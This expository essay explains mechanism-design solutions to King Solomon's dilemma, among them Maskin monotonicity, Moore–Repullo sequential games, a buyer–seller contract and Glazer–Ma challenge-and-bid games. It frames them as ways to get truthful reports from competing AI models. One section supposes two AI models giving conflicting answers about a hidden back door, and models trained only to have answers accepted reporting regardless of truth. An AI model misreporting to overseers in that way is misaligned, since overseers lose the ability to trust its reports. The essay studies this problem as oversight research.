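# Solomonic Mechanisms for Getting Truthful Reports from Competing AI Models

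## Solomon's dispute and the ideas needed to analyse it

Implementation theory is the branch of economics that studies how an authority can get the outcome it wants from people who know more than it does and have their own interests. One of its standard problems is a dispute in which two parties make contradictory claims before a judge. Both parties know which claim is true, but the judge cannot find out. Economists call this King Solomon's dilemma, after the biblical story, though they often study more ordinary disputes. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gives the example of a house renovation in which the owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but the court does not.

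Since the late 1980s, economists have designed games for such disputes in which a false claim leaves the party that makes it worse off. Each game relies on the truth affecting what the parties want, what they can prove or what they believe. The same problem now arises when two AI models contradict each other and the people in charge cannot check the answers.

### The judgment and its flaw

In 1 Kings 3, two women who share a house come before Solomon. Each has recently given birth to a son, one of the boys has died in the night, and both women claim the survivor. Nobody else was in the house. Solomon orders his men to cut the child in two and give each woman half. One woman begs him to let her rival have the child. The other says, "It shall be neither mine nor thine; divide it." Solomon awards the child to the woman who gave way.

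Solomon guessed correctly that the mother would rather lose her son than see him die, and that the impostor would not mind his death. But he also needed both women to misunderstand what he was doing. Serrano says that Solomon cheated, because he announced one set of rules and switched to another while the women were still playing by the first. Had the impostor known, she would probably have started crying too. Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, similarly argues that if both women had foreseen the switch, each would have named the other as the mother, and the king still could not have told which one was lying. The trick would also have been hard to repeat, because the biblical account ends with all Israel hearing of the judgment, so the next impostor would have known what to expect.

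### The dispute as a design problem

Serrano calls the two women Ann and Beth. They are the claimants, meaning parties who report to the judge and have a stake in the decision. The fact in dispute is called the state, which is α if Ann is the mother and β if Beth is. Solomon can give the child to Ann, give him to Beth or have him divided. Serrano ranks these outcomes from best to worst for each woman in each state.

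| State | Ann's ranking | Beth's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| α: Ann is the mother | Ann gets him, Beth gets him, divided | Beth gets him, divided, Ann gets him |
| β: Beth is the mother | Ann gets him, divided, Beth gets him | Beth gets him, Ann gets him, divided |

The judge knows this whole table but not which row is the real one, so he knows neither the state nor the claimants' actual preferences.

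The table reflects one interpretation of the story, in which the impostor is spiteful and would rather see the child divided than given to her rival. Gans and Holden (2022), in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*, instead read her words as indifference: if she cannot have the child, she does not care what happens to him. A game designed around one reading may fail under the other.

A *social choice rule* lists the outcome that the judge wants in each state. Solomon's rule, written f, is f(α) = "Ann gets him" and f(β) = "Beth gets him". A *mechanism* specifies the messages that each claimant may send and a function g that assigns an outcome (with any fines or payments) to every combination of messages. The design problem is to find a mechanism in which self-interested play by the claimants leads to f(α) in state α and f(β) in state β. The judge has to fix the mechanism beforehand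 and keep to it, which Solomon did not do.

### Why asking both claimants fails

Economists predict what claimants will do by looking for an equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither claimant can gain by changing only her own message. In symbols, messages m₁ and m₂ form a Nash equilibrium if claimant 1 likes g(m₁, m₂) at least as much as g(m₁′, m₂) for every other message m₁′ she could send, and the same holds for claimant 2.

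Suppose Solomon keeps to the rule he first announced. Each woman says who the mother is. If both name the same woman, she gets the child, and if they disagree, the child is cut in two. Let Ann be the true mother. Each woman gets 3 points for the outcome she ranks first of the three, 2 for her second choice and 1 for her last. Only the order of the points matters. Ann's points are listed first in each cell.

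| Ann is the mother | Beth names Ann | Beth names Beth |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann names Ann** | Ann gets him: 3, 1 | divided: 1, 2 |
| **Ann names Beth** | divided: 1, 2 | Beth gets him: 2, 3 |

Beth does better by naming herself whatever Ann says. She gets 2 points rather than 1 if Ann names Ann, and 3 rather than 2 if Ann names Beth. Ann can work this out, so she must choose between having the child divided and letting him live with Beth, and she names Beth. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the child to the impostor. If Beth is the mother, the roles are reversed and Ann gets him. The obvious procedure therefore does worse than a coin toss, because it gives the child to the wrong woman in both states.

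Announcing the trick as the rule does not help. Suppose the child goes to whichever woman gives way, and he is killed if both give way or neither does. This is the same game as before with the answers relabelled. Beth now does best to give way whatever Ann does. Ann can then keep her son alive only by insisting that he is hers, which under the new rule gives him to Beth.

Direct questioning can also fail in a milder way, which can sometimes be fixed. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) describes an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Both know the state, but the authority does not. It wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, because in each state that is the fuel both consumers rank first or second.

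| State | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oil wanted) | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| 2 (gas wanted) | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

Suppose the authority asks Alice and Bob to name the state, and tosses a coin between oil and gas when they disagree. Alice always says "state 2" because she prefers gas to oil in both states, and Bob always says "state 1" because he prefers oil in both. The authority therefore always tosses the coin, and makes the right choice half the time.

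In Maskin's better mechanism, Alice chooses Top or Bottom and Bob chooses Left or Right, with no mention of the state. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. In state 1, Bob prefers Left whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice then chooses Top because she prefers oil to nuclear power, so the result is oil. In state 2, Alice prefers Bottom whatever Bob does. Bob then chooses Right because he prefers gas to nuclear power, so the result is gas.

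Alice and Bob compare oil with gas the same way in both states, so the authority learned nothing from that comparison. It got its information from their rankings of coal and nuclear power, which change with the state, although it never meant to use either. Many of the mechanisms for Solomon's problem also depend on outcomes that the judge hopes never to carry out. But Solomon cannot copy Maskin's solution. Artemov points out that no mechanism gives the child to the true mother in Nash equilibrium, because Solomon's rule violates Maskin monotonicity, a condition on how rankings must shift between states.

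### Every equilibrium, or only one

Maskin's energy game has a single equilibrium in each state, and that equilibrium gives the right outcome. The game therefore achieves what economists call *full implementation*, which means that in every state, every equilibrium of the mechanism gives an outcome that the judge wants. *Partial implementation* requires only that at least one equilibrium in every state does so.

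Partial implementation gives rather little assurance to someone who cannot check the truth. Suppose a judge pays two claimants a small sum if their reports agree and nothing if they differ, and the claimants care only about the money. If each expects the other to tell the truth, each does best to tell it too, so honesty is an equilibrium and the judge has partial implementation. But if each expects the other to tell a particular lie, telling that lie is also an equilibrium and pays just as well. The judge receives two matching reports either way and cannot tell which equilibrium the claimants are playing.

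Whether a judge can fully implement a rule can depend on what the claimants know about each other. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024) gives a condition under which a rule that was not fully implementable becomes so when the claimants have more information about each other, because the extra information can eliminate unwanted equilibria.

Most of the early mechanisms assume that the state is *common knowledge* among the claimants, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This seems a fair description of two women who were alone in a house with two babies, and perhaps of Serrano's owner and contractor. The assumption is demanding because a claimant deciding what to say has to predict what her rival will do, which depends on what the rival expects her to do. Her decision can therefore change if there is doubt at any level of these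 expectations.

### Games with more than one move

In many of the mechanisms designed for Solomon's problem, the claimants move in turn. For example, one claimant makes a report, and the other then accepts or challenges it. Nash equilibrium is too permissive for such games because it allows a claimant to influence the play with a threat that it would never carry out.

*Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004), a chapter of a game theory textbook, has a simple example with two moves. A challenger firm decides whether to enter a market that an incumbent firm controls. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can acquiesce, which gives the challenger 2 and the incumbent 1, or fight, which leaves both with 0.

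One Nash equilibrium of this game relies on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out. The challenger stays out because the incumbent plans to fight, which would leave the challenger with 0 instead of 1. Planning to fight doesn't reduce the incumbent's payoff, since the challenger never enters. But if the challenger did enter, the incumbent would get 1 by acquiescing and 0 by fighting, so it would acquiesce. Reasoning backwards from that choice, the challenger expects to get 2 by entering, so it enters.

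A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is one that passes this kind of check. *Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms* (Pauly, 2018) defines it as strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning whatever remains of the game from any point onwards. As Osborne stresses, the strategies must therefore cover points that the players never reach. These points often matter most in a dispute. If the first claimant tells the truth, nobody challenges her or pays a fine, but she tells the truth because of what she expects would happen if she lied.

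The check applies to the claimants' plans but not to the judge, whom the theory assumes will carry out the rules. That is a generous assumption when the rules call for killing a child, which Solomon threatened but did not do. Gans and Holden regard such a threat as not credible, and they count it as an advantage of their own mechanism that it does not need one.

### Disputes over value and disputes over fact

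Economists have mostly treated Solomon's problem as a question of who values the child more. Perry and Reny's *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma* describes a judge who must award an object, at no cost, to whichever of several people values it most. In this version, the true mother is the woman who would pay more for the child. This makes the problem much easier to solve, because fines and prices that one woman would accept may deter the other. But it is doubtful that this is still Solomon's problem. Artemov objects that the impostor may be just as eager to have the baby as the mother is. Gans and Holden make the same objection and suggest that a distraught impostor might even want him more. The assumption that the rightful owner values the object most is often reasonable for a painting or a business asset, although a thief can value a painting more than its owner does.

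In other disputes, the fact at issue doesn't affect what either side wants. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, give the example of a personal injury trial in which the judge wants the compensation to equal the damage. The plaintiff prefers a larger payment and the defendant a smaller one, regardless of the damage. If neither side can prove anything, any given mechanism creates the same game whether the injury was slight or severe, so the equilibria are the same and the judge learns nothing. Glazer and Rubinstein (2024), in *Magical Implementation*, place Solomon's case in a similar setting, where facts known only to the two women determine who deserves the child and the analysis assumes no difference in what they want.

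The biblical story fits neither description exactly. Who gave birth to the child is a question of fact, and the women do not bid for him. But the answer affects what they want, because only the mother would rather see him alive with her rival than dead. Without that difference, Solomon could not have identified her by threatening to cut the child in two.

### The problem with AI models as claimants

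Suppose an overseer asks two AI models whether a large program contains a back door, a hidden way for an outsider to take control of it. One model answers yes and the other no, and the overseer's staff cannot settle the question in the time available. The models are the claimants, the overseer is the judge, and the state is whether the back door exists. The overseer can accept one of the answers, accept neither, or change the models' rewards, including the scores that steer their training. A model's wants, if it has any, depend largely on how its developers trained it. If they rewarded each model only for having its answer accepted, and the models learned to pursue only that, each would rank the overseer's options in the same order whether or not the back door exists. The overseer would face the same difficulty as the judge in the injury trial, where the plaintiff wants more money however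 slight the injury.

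## Maskin's limit and Moore and Repullo's sequential mechanism, 1977 to 1988

In 1977 Eric Maskin circulated a working paper on which social choice rules a judge can fully implement in Nash equilibrium. It was published in 1999 as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*. Whether a rule can be implemented depends on how the claimants' rankings differ between states, and Solomon's rule and many ordinary rules can't be implemented this way. In 1988 John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that a judge can get around most of this limit by having the claimants move in turn.

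### Maskin monotonicity

A rule is *Maskin monotonic* if the judge still wants the same outcome when the state changes, provided that the outcome does not fall relative to any other outcome in any claimant's ranking. In symbols, let Lᵢ(a, θ) be the set of outcomes that claimant i likes no better than a in state θ. The rule f is monotonic if a = f(θ) implies a = f(θ′) whenever Lᵢ(a, θ) is contained in Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every claimant i.

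Monotonicity is more restrictive than it looks, as Moore and Repullo show with an example in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988). Each household in a town values a bridge at 1, and the bridge costs less than the households would jointly pay. Then one household's value rises to 100. The old plan, with the old contributions, has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so under a monotonic rule that household's contribution stays the same. If the town wants people to contribute in line with what they gain, its rule can't be monotonic.

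Maskin proved that every rule a judge can fully implement in Nash equilibrium is monotonic. Suppose a mechanism fully implements a rule f, and in state θ the messages m₁ and m₂ form a Nash equilibrium with outcome a. Then neither claimant can get an outcome she prefers to a by changing only her own message. Now suppose the state changes to θ′, and every outcome that a claimant liked no better than a in θ is still no better than a for her. Neither claimant can gain by changing her message in θ′ either, so m₁ and m₂ are still a Nash equilibrium with outcome a. Full implementation allows only outcomes the judge wants in equilibrium, so the judge must want a in θ′ too.

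### Why Solomon's rule fails

Let a stand for giving the child to Ann, b for giving him to Beth and c for killing him. Ann is the mother in state α, and Beth is the mother in state β. Ann ranks a first in both states. Beth ranks a last in state α but second in state β, ahead of c. Solomon wants a in state α. The table lists the outcomes that each woman likes no better than a.

| | State α | State β |
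|---|---|---|
| Ann | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Beth | a | a, c |

Neither woman's list loses an outcome when the state changes from α to β. A monotonic rule would therefore give the child to Ann in state β as well, but Solomon wants to give him to Beth. Artemov observes that the only change involving a is that Beth likes it more in state β.

With only these three outcomes, the judge cannot even partially implement Solomon's rule. In state α, Beth ranks a last, so a can be an equilibrium outcome only if none of her replies to Ann's message changes it. Ann must therefore have a message that wins her the child whatever Beth does. By the same reasoning, Ann ranks b last in state β, so Beth must have a message that wins her the child whatever Ann does. Both messages cannot exist, because if the women sent them together, each would have to get the child. Artemov removes this contradiction by adding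 a fourth outcome, death for all, which both women rank last in both states. The judge can then threaten each woman with something worse than losing. However, Solomon's rule is still not monotonic, so the judge cannot fully implement it.

The energy authority in Maskin's fuel example could succeed because its rule is monotonic. If Alice and Bob tried to play the oil equilibrium in state 2, Alice would switch from Top to Bottom to get nuclear power, which she prefers to oil only in that state. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, call someone in Alice's position a whistle-blower and the outcome she switches to get a test allocation. Solomon has no whistle-blower when Beth is the mother but the women play the equilibrium that gives Ann the child. Ann has no complaint, and any outcome Beth prefers to this one is an outcome she would also prefer if Ann were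 the mother.

### Three or more claimants

Monotonicity is necessary, and Maskin also found that it is nearly sufficient when there are at least three claimants. The additional condition, *no veto power*, is that the judge must want any outcome that all the claimants but one rank first. Maskin and Sjostrom point out in *Implementation Theory* (2002) that this condition usually holds automatically when the claimants are dividing goods, because no two of them have the same favourite division. The 1977 paper did not fully prove that the two conditions suffice, and other economists supplied rigorous proofs between 1986 and 1988.

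The proof is a mechanism that works for any such rule. Each claimant names a state, an outcome and a whole number. If they all name the same state and the same outcome a, and the judge wants a in that state, they get a. If exactly one claimant dissents, she gets the outcome she named, but only if she would like it no better than a in the state the others reported. Otherwise they all get a. If the disagreement is wider, the numbers determine which claimant gets the outcome she named.

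When everyone tells the truth, a dissenter can only obtain something she likes no better, so nobody dissents. Suppose instead that everyone reports the same false state, and that the judge would not want the resulting outcome in the true state. Because the rule is monotonic, some claimant must prefer another outcome in the true state that she would not have preferred in the reported state. She can name that outcome and the judge must give it to her, so the false report is not an equilibrium. The numbers handle more complicated disagreements. Nearly every claimant could get her favourite outcome by changing her number, so such a disagreement can be an equilibrium only if all but at most one of them already have their favourite. By no veto power, the judge also wants that outcome.

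This mechanism depends on identifying a lone dissenter, which the judge can't do when there are only two claimants and they disagree. Some monotonic rules can still be implemented for two people who are trading goods, but Maskin and Sjostrom report a tighter limit when the claimants might have any strict rankings of the outcomes. If the judge also never wants an outcome when both claimants prefer some other one, the only rules he can implement in Nash equilibrium are those that always give the same claimant her favourite.

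Recent work has found the same limit under weaker assumptions about how people play. Banerjee and colleagues replaced Nash equilibrium with *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players' choices may depend on a shared signal. Players can approach such an equilibrium by following a simple learning rule and shifting towards the moves they regret not having made. Under this assumption, the judge can implement exactly the monotonic rules, even if he may use lotteries and payments, and whether there are two claimants or more.

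### Moving in turn

In a game with simultaneous messages, a change of state helps the judge only if it changes how somebody ranks the judge's desired outcome against others. Moore and Repullo realised that in a sequential game the judge can also use a change in how somebody ranks two undesired outcomes.

Their opening example has two people who trade two goods with each other. There are two possible states, C and L, which differ in how willing the traders are to substitute one good for the other. The judge wants f(C) in state C and f(L) in state L. Trader 1 prefers f(C) in both states, so he would like to report C whatever the truth is. The rule is not monotonic, and no simultaneous game implements it. The mechanism has three stages:

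1. Trader 1 reports L or C. If he reports L, the judge carries out f(L) and the game ends.
2. If he reports C, trader 2 either agrees, in which case the judge carries out f(C), or challenges.
3. After a challenge, trader 1 chooses between two further trades, x and y.

The judge picks x and y so that trader 1 prefers x in state C and y in state L. Suppose the true state is L and trader 1 has falsely reported C. Trader 2 will challenge, because trader 1 will then choose y, which trader 2 likes better than f(C). Trader 1 likes y less than f(L), so he does better to report L. If the true state is C, trader 1 would answer a challenge by choosing x. Trader 2 likes x less than f(C), so he lets the true report stand.

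If the traders instead had to commit to complete plans simultaneously, state L would have a second equilibrium. Trader 1 would report C and plan to choose x if challenged, which would deter trader 2 from challenging. But trader 1 prefers y in that state, so he would not carry out the plan if trader 2 did challenge. Subgame perfection eliminates this equilibrium for the same reason it eliminated the incumbent's threat to fight in Osborne's market-entry game.

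### What the theorem covers

Moore and Repullo proved that a similar approach works for almost any rule in what they call an economic environment. This means, roughly, that there is at least one divisible good, such as money, that everybody wants more of and that the judge can transfer between people. With three or more claimants, the judge can implement any rule. With two, he also needs an outcome that is bad for both, which he can usually create by wasting some of the good. The mechanism never needs more than three stages.

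Moore and Repullo replace monotonicity with a much weaker condition. Suppose the judge wants outcome a in state θ but not in state φ. There must be a chain of outcomes that starts with a and ends with x followed by y. At each link, some claimant must like the earlier outcome at least as much as the next one in state θ, and the claimant at the last link must also prefer y to x in state φ. Under Maskin's condition, the chain has only one link, so x is a. With a longer chain, the judge can start from a and use challenges to lead the claimants to the choice between x and y, where one claimant's preference depends on the true state.

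The judge still needs the truth to change what somebody wants. Maskin and Sjostrom stress that if a rule gives different outcomes in two states, at least one claimant must rank some pair of outcomes differently in those states, whatever the mechanism. So there is still no way to make the outcome of the injury trial depend on the damage, because the damage changes neither side's wants.

Having the women move in turn doesn't help Solomon either if the only outcomes he can use are a, b and c. The argument that each woman would need a sure way to win the child applies equally to plans for a sequential game, because every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. He needs something else that the women care about, and money is the obvious candidate.

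Moore and Repullo acknowledge weaknesses in their general construction. The claimants move simultaneously at every stage and name arbitrarily large numbers in the hope of winning the right to choose the outcome. Moore and Repullo call the resulting sets of strategies "unconvincingly rich" and say that they include these mechanisms to show what is possible rather than what is realistic.

They also offer a much simpler design for cases where people can pay each other. One claimant reports her own preferences, and a second claimant either agrees or challenges the report. After a challenge, the first claimant pays a large fine and chooses between two options. The judge has picked the options so that the first claimant will prefer one if her report was true and the other if the challenger is right. If her choice confirms the challenge, the challenger collects the fine. If it confirms her report,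 the challenger pays a fine of the same size. The two then swap roles. With more than two claimants, only one other person needs to know each person's preferences, and that person can serve as the challenger.

### The buyer and the seller

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) gives a numerical example of this design, taken from work by Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller is selling one item to a buyer. The item is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both can see the quality, but a court cannot. The two want a contract under which the buyer always gets the item and pays exactly what it is worth to him.

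The seller cares only about money, so the quality has no effect on her ranking of prices. The buyer would naturally like to say "low" every time. The rule is also not monotonic. When quality changes from low to high, a sale at 10 becomes more attractive to the buyer relative to not getting the item, and its position relative to a sale at any other price stays the same. It falls for nobody, yet the price is supposed to rise to 14. The contract therefore prescribes the following moves:

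1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he buys the item for 14 and the game ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller accepts this or challenges it. If she accepts, he buys the item for 10 and the game ends.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the item for 6. If he takes this counter-offer, the third party passes the fine on to the seller. If he refuses, the seller must also pay the third party 9, and a coin toss decides which of them gets the item.

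The next table gives the payoffs for every way the game can go, with the buyer's payoff first in each cell. A 50% chance of getting an item worth 14 counts as 7, and a 50% chance of getting one worth 10 counts as 5.

| Course of play | Worth 14 | Worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| "Low", accepted | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "Low", challenged, buyer takes the offer | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| "Low", challenged, buyer refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

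In the bottom row, the seller has a one-half chance of keeping the item, and Aghion and colleagues calculate her payoff using the item's value to the buyer. If the item is worth nothing to the seller, her payoff is −9 instead, and none of the conclusions change.

Suppose the item is worth 14 and the buyer has said "low". If the seller challenges, the buyer loses 9 whatever he does next. Taking the offer leaves him with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, and refusing leaves him with 7 − 9 = −2, so he takes it. The seller can predict this. She gets 9 + 6 = 15 from a challenge and 10 from accepting his report, so she challenges. The buyer can predict her challenge, so he compares −1 for lying with 0 for telling the truth and says "high" instead.

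Suppose the item is worth 10 and the buyer has truthfully said "low". If the seller challenges him, he gets 10 − 9 − 6 = −5 by taking the offer and 5 − 9 = −4 by refusing, so he refuses. A challenge would therefore leave the seller with 5 − 9 = −4 instead of 10, so she accepts his report. The buyer says "low" because it gets him 0, while "high" would get him −4. In both states, truthful reporting is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and nobody pays a fine.

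The counter-offer tests the buyer's report. He pays the fine whether or not he takes the offer, so the fine doesn't affect his choice. He compares buying the item at a price of 6 with a free half chance of getting it, and prefers to buy if it is worth more than 12 to him. A buyer who lied has an item worth 14 and prefers to buy, while a buyer who told the truth has one worth 10 and prefers the half chance. Any counter-offer between 5 and 7 would separate them. The court can't learn the item's quality by inspecting it, but it could tell from the buyer's choice whether he lied.

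The fine makes a detected lie unprofitable. A liar who takes the counter-offer gains 14 − 6 = 8 before the fine, so the fine must be more than 8, which is over twice the 4 he hoped to save by lying.

### The assumptions behind the result

The example assumes that the quality is common knowledge between buyer and seller. A seller who challenges by mistake gets a payoff of −4 instead of 10, so she has to be confident about both what she saw and what the buyer saw. Aghion and colleagues later showed that truth-telling can break down with even a very small chance of error.

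The buyer and seller must also each believe that the other is rational and that the other believes the same of them. Serrano describes equilibrium as the benchmark that fits common knowledge of rationality. The payoffs in the table show how confident each must be. When the item is worth 14, the seller gains from a challenge only if she thinks the buyer is more than about 71% likely to take the counter-offer. The buyer is better off telling the truth only if he thinks she is more than 80% likely to challenge a lie. Moore and Repullo thought that people who move in turn would very probably play the subgame-perfect equilibrium, since the reasoning is easier to follow than in a simultaneous game. But rationality here also includes indifference to revenge. A buyer caught lying loses only 1 by refusing the counter-offer, while his refusal costs the seller 17. If she expects him to refuse, she will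 let the lie pass. Economists later tested such mechanisms in the laboratory.

The judge must be able to impose fines as large as the mechanism requires. Moore and Repullo's simple design works if the fine is "sufficiently large", and they assume a limit on how much anyone could gain, so that a large enough fine exists. They do not ask whether the claimants could pay it. If the buyer in the example could pay no more than 5, a lie would still leave him with 14 − 5 − 6 = 3 after the seller challenged it, so he would lie even if he were certain to be caught.

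Finally, someone has to carry out the threats, even those that leave both parties worse off than necessary. After a refusal, the coin toss may leave the item with a seller who has no use for it, and she and the buyer would then both gain from a private sale. If they would split that gain equally and the item is worth 14, refusing the counter-offer is now worth 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 to the buyer before the fine, while taking it is worth 8. A liar would therefore refuse, just as an honest buyer does, and the counter-offer would no longer distinguish them. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, worked out which rules survive when the parties cannot commit to avoiding such bargains. Maskin and Sjostrom report that these bargains do little harm to the general results when three or more people are dividing goods, but can make a judge's task much harder when there are only two.

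## Glazer and Ma's solution for claimants who know each other's valuations, 1989 to 2005

Moore and Repullo's theorem implies that a judge who can use money can settle Solomon's dispute, but they did not present their general construction as realistic. A year later, in *Efficient Allocation of a "Prize"*, Glazer and Ma (1989) designed a game specifically for this dispute.

Glazer and Ma first turned the dispute into a question about money. *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem* (Guha, 2014) describes their version, in which two claimants value one indivisible object differently. A claimant's valuation is the largest sum she would pay for the object. Both claimants know both valuations, but the judge does not know which claimant values the object more. The rightful owner is assumed to have the higher valuation, and the judge wants her to get the object without paying. The examples below use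 a painting worth 100 to its owner and 50 to an impostor.

### Why an auction is not enough

If the judge did not mind making the owner pay, an ordinary second-price auction would solve the problem, as Qin and Yang (2009) point out in *Make a guess*. Each claimant bids in secret, and the higher bidder gets the painting and pays the amount of the lower bid. A claimant can't do better than to bid her true valuation, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. If she bid less, she might miss the painting at a price she would have accepted, and if she bid more, she might have to buy it for more than it is worth to her. So the owner bids 100, the impostor bids 50, and the owner wins and pays 50.

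The rightful owner gets the painting but pays 50 for her own property. Qin and Yang add that the impostor has no reason to stay away, because taking part costs her nothing. The judge cannot fix this by promising to refund the winner. If the claimants expected a refund, both would bid as high as the rules allowed, because the winner would get her money back.

### When the judge knows the two valuations

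Glazer and Ma began with an easier case in which the judge knows that the valuations are 100 and 50, but not which claimant has which. Ponti (2000), in *Splitting the Baby in Two*, sets out the rules for this case:

1. The first claimant says "mine" or "hers". If she says "hers", the second claimant gets the painting free.
2. If the first says "mine", the second also says "mine" or "hers". If she says "hers", the first claimant gets the painting free.
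3. If both say "mine", the second claimant gets the painting but must pay a price between the two valuations, say 75. The first claimant pays a small fine, say 10.

Suppose the impostor speaks second. If she says "mine" after the owner has done so, she would pay 75 for something worth 50 to her, so she says "hers". The owner can therefore safely claim the painting. If the owner speaks second, she is willing to pay 75 for a painting worth 100 to her, so she would answer a false claim with "mine". The impostor would then pay 10 and get nothing, so she says "hers" at the start. Either way, the owner gets the painting free. Pauly used this game to demonstrate a method for verifying mechanisms the way computer scientists verify programs, and formally proved that the right outcome is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

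The game also has bad Nash equilibria. In one, the owner speaks first and gives up the painting because the impostor plans to claim it whatever happens. The impostor would lose 25 by carrying out this plan, so subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium. Ponti was less willing to exclude it, because people who learn the game by playing it repeatedly may settle on this outcome if impostors carry out the plan often enough in early rounds.

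His remedy is a lottery. When both say "mine", one of them, chosen at random, must buy the painting for 75, and the other pays nothing. With even odds, the owner gains an average of 12.5 from a double claim and the impostor loses an average of 12.5. The owner now gains by claiming the painting, whatever the impostor plans to do, so the threat no longer works. But the judge can't set up this lottery unless he knows a price between the two valuations.

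### When the judge does not know the valuations

Glazer and Ma also designed a game for a judge who has no such price to set. The claimants produce one themselves by bidding. Bag and Sabourian (2004), in *Distributing Awards Efficiently*, give the rules for any number of claimants, and for two they come down to the following:

1. The first claimant says "mine" or "not mine". If she says "not mine", the second claimant gets the painting free.
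2. If she says "mine", the second claimant decides whether to challenge. If she doesn't, the first claimant gets the painting free.
3. After a challenge, each claimant pays the judge a fee, here 10.
4. The first claimant then makes a bid and pays it. The second sees this bid, makes her own and pays that too. The higher bidder gets the painting, and the second claimant wins a tie.

Suppose the owner moves first and says "mine", and the impostor challenges. The impostor can win by matching the owner's bid, and she gains from doing so if the bid is below 50. The owner therefore bids 50. Matching that would gain the impostor nothing, so she bids 0 and loses. (If she were going to match a bid of exactly 50, the owner would bid slightly more, so in equilibrium she doesn't match it.) The owner ends up with 100 − 10 − 50 = 40, and the impostor with −10. The impostor would get 0 by not challenging,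 so she lets the owner's claim stand.

If the impostor moves first and says "mine", and the owner challenges her, the owner will match any bid below 100. The impostor would have to bid 100 to win something worth 50 to her, so she bids 0. The owner also bids 0 and wins the tie. This leaves the owner with 90 and the impostor with −10. The owner would therefore challenge a false claim, so the impostor does better to say "not mine".

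The table gives the payoffs for each course of play, with the owner's first in each cell.

| Course of play | Owner moves first | Impostor moves first |
|---|---|---|
| "Not mine" | 0, 50 | 100, 0 |
| "Mine", no challenge | 100, 0 | 0, 50 |
| "Mine", then a challenge | 40, −10 | 90, −10 |

In equilibrium, the game ends in the second row if the owner moves first and in the top row if the impostor does. The owner gets the painting either way, and nobody pays a fee or makes a bid. The judge never learns that the painting is worth 100 to one claimant and 50 to the other.

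Without the fee, an impostor who moved second could challenge at no cost, and the owner would have to bid 50 to keep the painting. The fee must also be below 100, or the owner would not challenge a false claim. So the judge needs to know some sum that the owner would certainly pay.

The rule that losers also pay their bids stops an impostor from bidding high without risk. If only the winner paid, an impostor moving first could safely bid 99, because she would expect the owner to match it. The owner would gain 1 from the bidding and lose 10 on the fee, so she would not challenge, and the impostor would keep the painting. For convenience, the tie rule lets the second bidder win by matching the first bid, so she does not have to find the smallest possible sum above it.

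In theory any positive fee will do, but a small one deters an impostor only if she is confident that she will be challenged. An impostor who moves first gains 50 if her claim goes unchallenged and loses the fee if it is challenged. With a fee of 10, she is better off telling the truth only if she thinks a challenge is more than 83% likely. Raising the fee to 50 lowers that threshold to 50%.

The claimants also need to know each other's valuations. Suppose the owner moves first and mistakenly believes that the painting is worth only 30 to the impostor. After a challenge she would bid 30, and the impostor would match her bid and gain 50 − 30 − 10 = 10, so an impostor who knew of her mistake would challenge.

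### Moore's simpler version

John Moore published a simpler version in 1992, which Elbittar and Di Giannatale (2010) describe in *King Solomon's Dilemma*. The first claimant either claims the object or gives it up, as before. If she claims it, the second claimant either agrees or challenges by naming a price. After a challenge, the first claimant pays a fixed fine and decides whether to match the price. If she matches it, she gets the object at that price, and the challenger pays the same fixed fine. If she doesn't, the challenger gets the object at that price.

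With the same valuations and a fine of 10, the owner can challenge with a price of 50 if the impostor moves first and claims the painting. The impostor gains nothing by matching that price, so the owner gets the painting for a net gain of 50 and the impostor loses 10. The impostor therefore doesn't claim the painting. If the owner moves first and the impostor challenges, she will match any price below 100. The impostor would have to name 100 or more to win, losing at least 50, and would lose the fine of 10 at any lower price. The impostor does best to agree with the owner's claim, so nobody pays in either case.

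Moore's version removes the second bid. After a challenge there is one price and a yes-or-no answer, so the game takes at most three moves instead of four. Losers also no longer need to pay their bids, because an impostor who moves first can't name a high price expecting to lose. She can only refuse the owner's price or accept and pay it.

However, the simpler game is more exposed to spite. Suppose the owner has claimed the painting and the impostor challenges with a price of 99. The owner matches it, because she ends up with 100 − 99 − 10 = −9 if she does and −10 if she refuses. The impostor has spent 10 to wipe out the owner's entire gain. In Glazer and Ma's game, an impostor who spends the same 10 would cost the owner about 60 if the owner goes on to win the painting, counting the fee and the bid she needs to keep it. Both theories rule out such a challenge by assuming that an impostor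 cares only about her own gains. But Guha cites an experiment by Zizzo and Oswald in which two-thirds of the players paid to destroy other players' money.

Moore also designed a game for Solomon's problem in which the claimants don't take turns. According to Bag and Sabourian, he criticised it himself because it relied on an integer game, where players compete by naming large numbers, a device he and Repullo had already found unconvincing.

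### Three or more claimants

Glazer and Ma proved their result for two claimants and outlined a longer game for three or more. Bag and Sabourian found that the longer game has equilibria in which the wrong claimant gets the prize.

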